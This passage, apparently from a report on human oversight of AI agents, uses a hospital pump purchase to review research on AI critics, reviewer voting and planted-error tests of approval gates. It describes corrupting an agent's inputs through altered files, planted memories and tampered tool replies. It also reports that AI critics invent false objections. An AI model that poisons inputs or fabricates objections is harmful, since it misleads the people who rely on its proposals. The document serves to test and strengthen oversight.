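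In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each with help from an AI chatbot. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This group's final answers were 73% correct, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 75%. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001).

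That last result is less firm than its p-value suggests, because it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer in general, and the researchers found no good evidence that they resisted wrong answers more than right ones. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less well. The two arguments may simply have made people more reluctant to follow the AI, although Recchia and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on the questions where the AI was right.

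They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot had changed its position and supported the right answer. In another 40, the person had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by asking several questions, or both. This kind of questioning would help little with the pump proposal, because the agent can answer every question consistently from the supplier's file.

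The second study let people consult sources other than the AI. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. For each question, all of them saw an answer from GPT-4, an old OpenAI model whose answers were right 75% of the time. About half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

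The research questions did not help. People who had them got 73% right, against 74% for those who didn't, and in the first wave of 67 participants they did slightly worse. Domain experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to useful information. A separate group of ten people who researched without seeing any AI answer also got 73%.

Online research also made people more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong, even in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Someone who finds support for one of the AI's claims may take it as support for the conclusion.

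These results suggest that a critic that only asks questions may not help much. A manager told only to research pump reliability would probably go to the supplier's own website. The critic is more likely to help if it names a specific record and someone outside the supplier's control who holds it.

All these experiments tested whether people could reject false answers. None falsified the documents behind an answer, so they can't show how much more often reviewers would catch corrupted premises if they had an adversarial summary.

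### A second AI's recommendation

Disagreement between AIs can encourage people to keep their own view. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date wanted a second date. About 30 people did each task with three AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. They answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

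| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three AIs agree | One AI dissents | Adopted the right answer of a correct majority: all three AIs agree | One AI dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one AI dissented, people were much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to give up a wrong one. The researchers did not choose which cases would produce a dissent, so those cases may have differed in other ways. Accuracy was no better with five AI advisers than with three, and when the five split three to two, their advice did not improve people's answers.

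Three purchasing agents that read the same supplier's file would all recommend the new pump. Their agreement would look like strong evidence to a manager with doubts, and participants most often abandoned a right answer when faced with this kind of agreement. A second AI is more useful if the hospital asks it to estimate the pump's failure rate without the supplier's documents. If it finds no data, the manager learns that the 0.4% failure rate has no outside support.

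Another approach keeps the person's judgement independent of the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and, if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. They simulated it by recombining more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, in areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. The procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide after seeing the AI's advice.

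But the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. When a correct person disagreed with a wrong AI, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice directly kept their correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It is therefore attractive for general accuracy but a poor choice for catching corrupted premises, since the AI is usually wrong when its proposal is built on one.

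### Voting among several reviewers

The highest human accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues came from combining individual votes. After 216 people had each judged a debate alone, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. By majority vote, 43.1% of the groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, 45.8% were right before and 65.3% after. Both gains are statistically significant, but after the debate weighted voting got only two more groups right than simple voting. The members of these groups never voted together, and among 127 people who did discuss a debate in small groups, discussion left accuracy unchanged.

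Arithmetic explains most of the benefit. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%.

By the same formula, majority voting helps the hospital only when most reviewers would notice the fault. If each of three managers has an 8% chance of objecting to the false failure rate, the chance that at least two object is only 1.8%, so a majority vote is less likely to catch the error than a single manager is.

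A better rule for rare faults is to investigate whenever any one reviewer objects. If three managers each independently object to 8% of faulty proposals, the chance that at least one objects to a given faulty proposal is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. If they also object to 8% of sound proposals, about 22% of those will need investigating too, so an objection should lead to a phone call, not automatic rejection. The real gain would be smaller, because three managers who read the same screen tend to miss the same things. The hospital could reduce this overlap by giving each manager a different source to check.

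### A critic that always objects

Designers worry that people will soon ignore a critic that objects to every proposal, and such objections wouldn't help reviewers tell which proposals are corrupted. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposals are corrupted and the critic objects only when an outside record contradicts a premise. If this happens for five of the corrupted proposals and ten of the sound ones, one objection in three is justified, but the critic misses the other five corrupted proposals.

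AI critics also invent flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on scientific papers, including copies with no added errors, and a panel judged which objections were clearly false. For most systems, the panel put fewer than 10% of objections in that category. But among the leading systems, it judged 30% of mathematical objections false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. This is another reason to leave the pump proposal's multiplication to an ordinary program.

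Pressure to reject does harm even when nobody invents anything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overrides introduced errors about twice as often as they removed them. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling its good advice from its bad.

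There is some evidence of the fatigue that designers fear. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in group discussions. One participant with a minority opinion felt less isolated, but another thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to save energy by deciding without the AI. The paper suggests that too much challenge overloads people until they stop using the tool, but it presents this as a hypothetical model and did not measure such a decline.

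The best reply to the objection is to show criticism selectively. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes software that learned from past decisions how people react to different AI-written analyses, then selected which ones to show. In a randomised experiment, people who saw the selected analyses were more accurate and less prone to overreliance than people who were shown analyses in other ways. The software needs a history of decisions with known outcomes, which a hospital may not have for large purchases.

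Letting people request a second opinion may also help. In an experiment with 336 people reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), those who asked for second opinions relied less on wrong AI advice without rejecting more good advice. This held only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, which fits the idea that people listen to a critic who rarely objects. But those who ask may already have doubts, and a manager convinced by the pump proposal has no reason to ask. For a purchase of this size, the software should run the critic every time and show an objection only when there is evidence for it.

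### When the critic accuses someone

A critic that suspects a file was falsified is in effect accusing the supplier of lying, and people resist such accusations from an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and operations, each with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

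When the AI called a statement deceptive, people's judgements were on average 19 points more trusting than the AI's on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement truthful, they were only five points more suspicious. The gap for statements called deceptive grew with the AI's expressed confidence. Part of that growth may come from the scale itself, because a more confident verdict is farther from the midpoint, and so farther from a cautious person's answer.

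The resistance made people less accurate. The better detector would rate a random lie as more deceptive than a random true statement 90% of the time, but the people who used it did so only 76% of the time. Loconte and colleagues say the likely reasons are that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, overestimate their own ability to spot lies, and face social consequences if they accuse someone falsely.

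This is a serious problem for a critic that says "The supplier's file is probably false," but it may be less serious for one that reports a discrepancy. The participants had only a story and a verdict, with nothing they could check. A manager who reads that another hospital logged four failures in 100 pump-years can phone that hospital without calling anyone a liar, since the supplier may have made an honest mistake or tested the pump under easier conditions. No one has tested whether this wording would overcome the resistance.

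### A case against the pump purchase

Evidence also seems safer than a verdict because people may defer to the critic as readily as to the agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always follow the AI assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind team tested assistants that helped people check facts in AI output. Showing the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict led to overreliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

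If the critic finds the other hospital's records, the manager could therefore read:

> The proposal uses the supplier's failure rate of 0.4% a year. A hospital on the purchasing department's list has run 50 of these pumps for two years and recorded four failures, which is 4% a year. At that rate, the new pump costs $1,300 more than the current one over five years. The records do not show whether that hospital uses the pumps more heavily.

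The last sentence gives the manager a reason to hesitate before rejecting the purchase. The critic should be free to report that it found no conflict, because an AI told it must always object is more likely to invent a flaw. When the critic finds no conflict, the text should include that finding and the name and number of someone to ask.

The summary should appear beside the agent's case so that the manager can compare the two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper from Carro's group, found that the second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns. A critic that always speaks last may therefore persuade the manager even when its case is weaker.

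The hospital also has to protect the critic's evidence from tampering. If the purchasing agent chooses which records the critic reads, or passes on its own summary of them, one false file can mislead both the agent and the critic. The critic should fetch the other hospital's records itself, through a connection that neither the agent nor the supplier can alter.

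## Testing an approval gate with planted errors

Even if a hospital arranges its sources, screen and critic well, it needs to plant errors to find out whether its managers would stop the false pump order.

An auditor with a checklist can confirm that overseers have been trained and that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the alternative of testing the overseers themselves. This requires people who know how to run experiments, and there is no agreed rule for how often to repeat the tests. In their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) want oversight tests to measure whether a person detects a planted error and how supervision changes with fatigue. They don't accept the mere presence of "an approval widget" as evidence.

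### Choosing what to corrupt

The tester first decides which kinds of corruption to include. The three points of entry that Li and colleagues attacked (what the agent reads, remembers and gets from its tools) make a good starting list, to which the hospital should add withheld evidence. For the pumps, the errors might be:

| Kind of corruption | What the tester changes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
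| Altered document | The supplier's file gives a failure rate of 0.4% instead of 4% | Another hospital's maintenance records |
| Planted memory | The agent's notes mention a successful trial that never took place | The hospital's list of trials |
| Tampered tool reply | The maintenance database returns 3% a year for the current pump instead of 1% | The engineers' own logbook |
| Withheld evidence | The supplier's file leaves out every year after the first | A request for the later years |

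Each planted error needs an entry in the last column that a reviewer could check during a working day. If reviewers have no access to anything that contradicts the false premise, they can stop the proposal only by luck.

Planted errors also differ greatly in difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault 75% of the time in one task and 8% of the time in another. A hospital that plants easy errors one year and hard ones the next will see its catch rate fall even if its reviewers haven't changed.

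### Building matched pairs

The tester takes the inputs to a past proposal whose premises somebody has verified, corrupts one input in a copy, and has the agent write a proposal from each version. Typing a false figure into a finished proposal is quicker, but it can leave contradictions that a real falsification would not, and it gives the agent no chance to notice the problem. If the agent does notice the corrupted input, the tester should credit the agent and leave that pair of proposals out of the reviewers' test.

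The agent recommends keeping the current pump when given the true rate of 4%, but switching to the new one when given the false rate of 0.4%. Each reviewer sees only one of the two versions, chosen at random.

If every corrupted version recommended a purchase, a reviewer who rejected all purchases would get a perfect score. In half of the pairs, the falsified record should therefore make a good product look bad. Some sound proposals should contain surprising but true figures, or reviewers will learn to object to anything surprising.

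Before the test, the tester can show 20 pairs of original and corrupted versions to a colleague from another department and ask them to pick the corrupted one in each pair without using outside sources. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the planted errors can be spotted from the text alone.

### Running the test safely

Test proposals should arrive in the usual queue, at the usual times and in the usual format. Approving one must have no effect. The purchasing system should keep its own list of test proposals and never execute them, because a block on the approval page alone could fail. As a second safeguard, test orders should use a supplier account that can't receive orders. The tester should leave urgent decisions out of the test.

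The agent should prepare test proposals in an isolated session, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, so that a planted note can't stay in its memory and enter a real proposal months later. A manager who suspects the 0.4% may phone the supplier about a file that the tester falsified, so somebody who knows about the test should be on call to step in before the manager accuses the supplier.

The review screen should include a field for reviewers to list any statements they doubt and explain why, whether they approve or reject the proposal. The software should also record how long the review took and which sources the reviewer opened.

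In the debriefing, the reviewer learns that the proposal was a test, which premise was false and where the true figure was. The sound version then goes through a real review. Debriefing reviewers immediately teaches them the most, but it changes what later tests measure. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the study. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults before seeing their results and 18 of 35 afterwards, though practice may explain part of the rise. A hospital that wants to know how its reviewers do without such feedback should wait until the end of the first round to debrief them, and meanwhile send the sound versions to other reviewers.

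### Scoring the decision and the reason separately

A manager who rejects the pump order because the budget is tight has stopped a corrupted proposal without detecting anything. The tester should therefore record two results for each corrupted proposal:

| | Named the false premise | Did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped the proposal** | Detected the corruption and acted | Stopped it for another reason |
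| **Approved the proposal** | Had the right doubt but went ahead | Missed it |

These outcomes call for different remedies. Reviewers who miss the false premise may need better sources, while those who doubt it and approve anyway may need more time or clearer authority to refuse. Reviewers may also sense a problem without being able to identify it. Participants in Li and colleagues' study noticed something odd three times as often as they could explain it.

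Two people should score the written reasons independently, because such judgements vary. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a second researcher sorted a sample of the participants' messages and agreed with the first on 75% of them.

### Why the catch rate alone misleads

Suppose one group of reviewers catches 25% of corrupted proposals and objects to 5% of sound ones, while a second group catches 50% and objects to 30%. The second group may catch more only because it objects more readily.

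Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to raise an alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to describe how an overseer needs available cues and must detect and interpret them. Interpretation depends partly on how serious the consequences of errors and interventions seem.

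The theory's measure of ability is the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre. Reviewers who flag sound and corrupted proposals equally often have a d′ of 0. For the two groups,

first group: d′ = z(0.25) − z(0.05) = −0.67 + 1.64 = 0.97

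second group: d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.30) = 0 + 0.52 = 0.52.

The first group is better at telling corrupted proposals from sound ones, although it catches fewer corrupted ones. If its members became more willing to object, and raised false alarms on 30% of sound proposals as the second group does, the theory predicts that they would catch about 67% of the corrupted ones. This assumes that the strength of a reviewer's doubts follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of proposal, an assumption the hospital can check only roughly.

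If a group raises no false alarms, which is likely in a small test, d′ becomes infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used the theory in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information people received beforehand and the screen design significantly affected how well they detected errors.

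### What a gate achieves

Whether a gate makes approved proposals safer also depends on how common corruption is. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are corrupted, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Then

corrupted share of approved proposals = *p*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

share of flags that are right = *p* × *h* ÷ [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

If 1% of proposals are corrupted, the first group lets through 0.0075 ÷ (0.0075 + 0.9405) = 0.79%. The table adds a third, much better group:

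| Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Corrupted share of approved proposals | Share of flags that are right | Flags per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 0.97 | 0.79% | 5% | 52 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.72% | 2% | 302 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.21% | 14% | 58 |

The first gate reduces the share of corrupted proposals only from 1% to 0.79%. Even with an 80% catch rate, about six in seven flags are false alarms.

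The second group can be the better choice despite its lower d′, depending on the costs of checks and losses. Per 1,000 proposals, it raises 250 more flags, 2.5 of them on corrupted proposals. The extra flags cost $125,000 if each leads to a $500 check. If every proposal were as large as the pump order and the check exposed the corruption half of the time, the hospital would avoid another $325,000 in losses. It would do better still with the first group's reviewers if they objected more readily. The hospital should therefore use d′ to compare reviewers or screens, and use its costs to decide how much doubt should trigger a check.

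### How many planted errors a test needs

A small test measures the catch rate imprecisely. If reviewers stop 15 of 60 corrupted proposals, the observed catch rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 37%.

To compare two screens, the hospital needs enough corrupted proposals in each group to detect a difference that matters. For true catch rates *h*₁ and *h*₂ with average *m*, a standard formula gives the number per group:

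*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*h*₁(1 − *h*₁) + *h*₂(1 − *h*₂))]² ÷ (*h*₂ − *h*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 25% from one of 50% takes about 58 corrupted proposals in each group, or more if each reviewer judges several, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Differences in d′ are harder to establish. With 60 corrupted and 60 sound proposals, the first group's d′ of 0.97 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.6, which includes the second group's 0.52. The hospital can narrow the interval with little extra effort by adding sound proposals, since it already has plenty, but somebody must have verified their premises.

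If one proposal in a hundred contains a planted error, planting 58 errors takes 5,800 proposals. A hospital that reviews 1,000 a year would need nearly six years, which is too long. It could instead compare two screens in a short exercise where a quarter of the proposals are corrupted, and separately plant a few errors in daily work. The exercise will probably overstate both catch rates, but the comparison is still fair because both groups face the same conditions.

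### Airport screening as a precedent

Airports have continuously tested their screeners this way for years. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags. Under the European Union's aviation security rules (2023), screeners must get no warning that a false image is coming. Afterwards, a message shows whether the screener found or missed it, and the system records each screener's results. Only authorised people may manage the system, it must not impair the equipment's normal operation, and its library of images must be realistic and up to date. Some systems show a stored picture of a whole bag instead, and these must reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same picture twice within 12 months.

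*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 images of fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bag scans. When a screener spotted one, it disappeared and the screener had to examine the real bag again. Likewise, when a reviewer catches a planted error, an approval gate needs to remove it and have the reviewer examine the real proposal again.

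Screeners' scores on projected images predicted their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score. This is good evidence that planted threats measure a real skill, at least for objects that are visible in the image. No comparable study has linked planted false premises to real ones.

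The airport data also show how many tests it takes to judge an individual. Buser and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Retraining or penalising someone calls for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling data and using a large, representative library. A purchasing manager may see five planted errors a year, so the hospital should use the results to judge the gate, not to rank its staff.

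The airport's system could not supply a usable false alarm rate, because screeners also stopped many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Without that rate, nobody can calculate d′. An approval gate test avoids this problem if it includes sound proposals matched to the ones with planted errors.

### Why tests make reviewers look better than they are

Planted errors are usually more common than real ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Airports raise the number of threats that screeners see, partly to counter this effect. The higher frequency is part of the screeners' normal work for as long as the programme runs. A hospital that tests for one month and then stops can't assume that its reviewers will stay as alert.

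Reviewers who know about the test may also be more careful. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied knew the system was monitoring them. They found 79% of the real items in covert tests at the X-ray machine and a larger share of the projected ones. The covert items may have been harder to find, so knowledge of the test may not explain the whole gap. Hiring rules or contracts may require the hospital to tell staff that tests take place, but it doesn't have to tell them when.

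People can also learn to recognize test items without looking for the threat itself. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a purchasing test, the equivalent might be a supplier nobody has heard of or a file with the wrong date format.

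The timing of a test also matters. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some agent outputs openly failed their checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a test run in the week after a publicised fraud would probably overstate how well reviewers usually catch errors.

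Feedback creates a different risk. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that no projected image was present may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Similarly, a manager who objects to the pump order and then sees the message "This is not a test" may drop a justified objection. The manager should instead see a message that the objection still needs an answer.

### Measuring what an intervention changes

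Stopping a bad proposal helps only if something better follows, and every needless interruption wastes time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) accounts for both in its score for overseers of agents. The overseers are AI models, so the results don't show how people would do, but people could be scored the same way.

In their test, agents handle refunds, cancellations and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, the overseer can let it proceed or replace it, but can replace only one action per run. The researchers then restore the shop to its state before that action and let the agent finish the job five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, minus five points for intervening. The runs with the original action serve as a control, so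 the overseer gets no credit for successes that the agent would have had anyway.

Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Each of the five overseers interrupted between 1 and 8 of the good runs, and their net scores ranged from 18 to 29 points.

The charge made little difference because most runs were failing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the top overseer, raised success on failing runs by 45.5 points and interrupted 2 of the 25 good runs. If only 10 runs in 1,000 were failing, it would gain about 455 points in total and lose about 444 to charges, mostly for interrupting good runs. A hospital that adopts this score should mix in a realistic share of sound proposals and set the charge from its own costs. A $500 check is about 0.2% of the possible loss on the pumps, so a charge of five points out of a hundred would be far too high.

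Telling managers that a proposal contains an error and asking them to find it would be an easier test, but it might measure a different skill from the one they need at the gate. In the same experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at finding the decisive mistake after being told that a run had failed, with a repair score of 45.2 points. On the same failing runs, it scored only 30.6 when it had to decide during the run whether to intervene.

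### Signs that a gate is failing

Between tests, the hospital can check its ordinary approval records. A screen of 500 words takes about two minutes to read, so an approval after ten seconds shows that the manager didn't read it. Other bad signs are sources that nobody opens, independent figures that always match the agent's, and written reasons that never mention a premise.

The share of proposals that reviewers flag limits how high their catch rate can be. If 1% of proposals are corrupted and reviewers flag 0.3% of all proposals, they catch at most 30% of the corrupted ones, even if every flag is right. The hospital has to estimate the share of proposals that are corrupted, but it can calculate the limit for several plausible values.

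Reviewers' confidence ratings help much less. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden fault. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, because these tended to be higher on the tasks where they caught the fault.

A long review is weak evidence that the reviewer caught the fault. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but the longer time included repairing the code. Counting clicks and keystrokes could also mislead, because people who fixed the fault spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups, so a hospital has little reason to buy such equipment.

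A gate with none of these warning signs may still miss most corrupted premises, so the hospital should repeat the planted-error test whenever it changes the agent, the screen or the reviewers.
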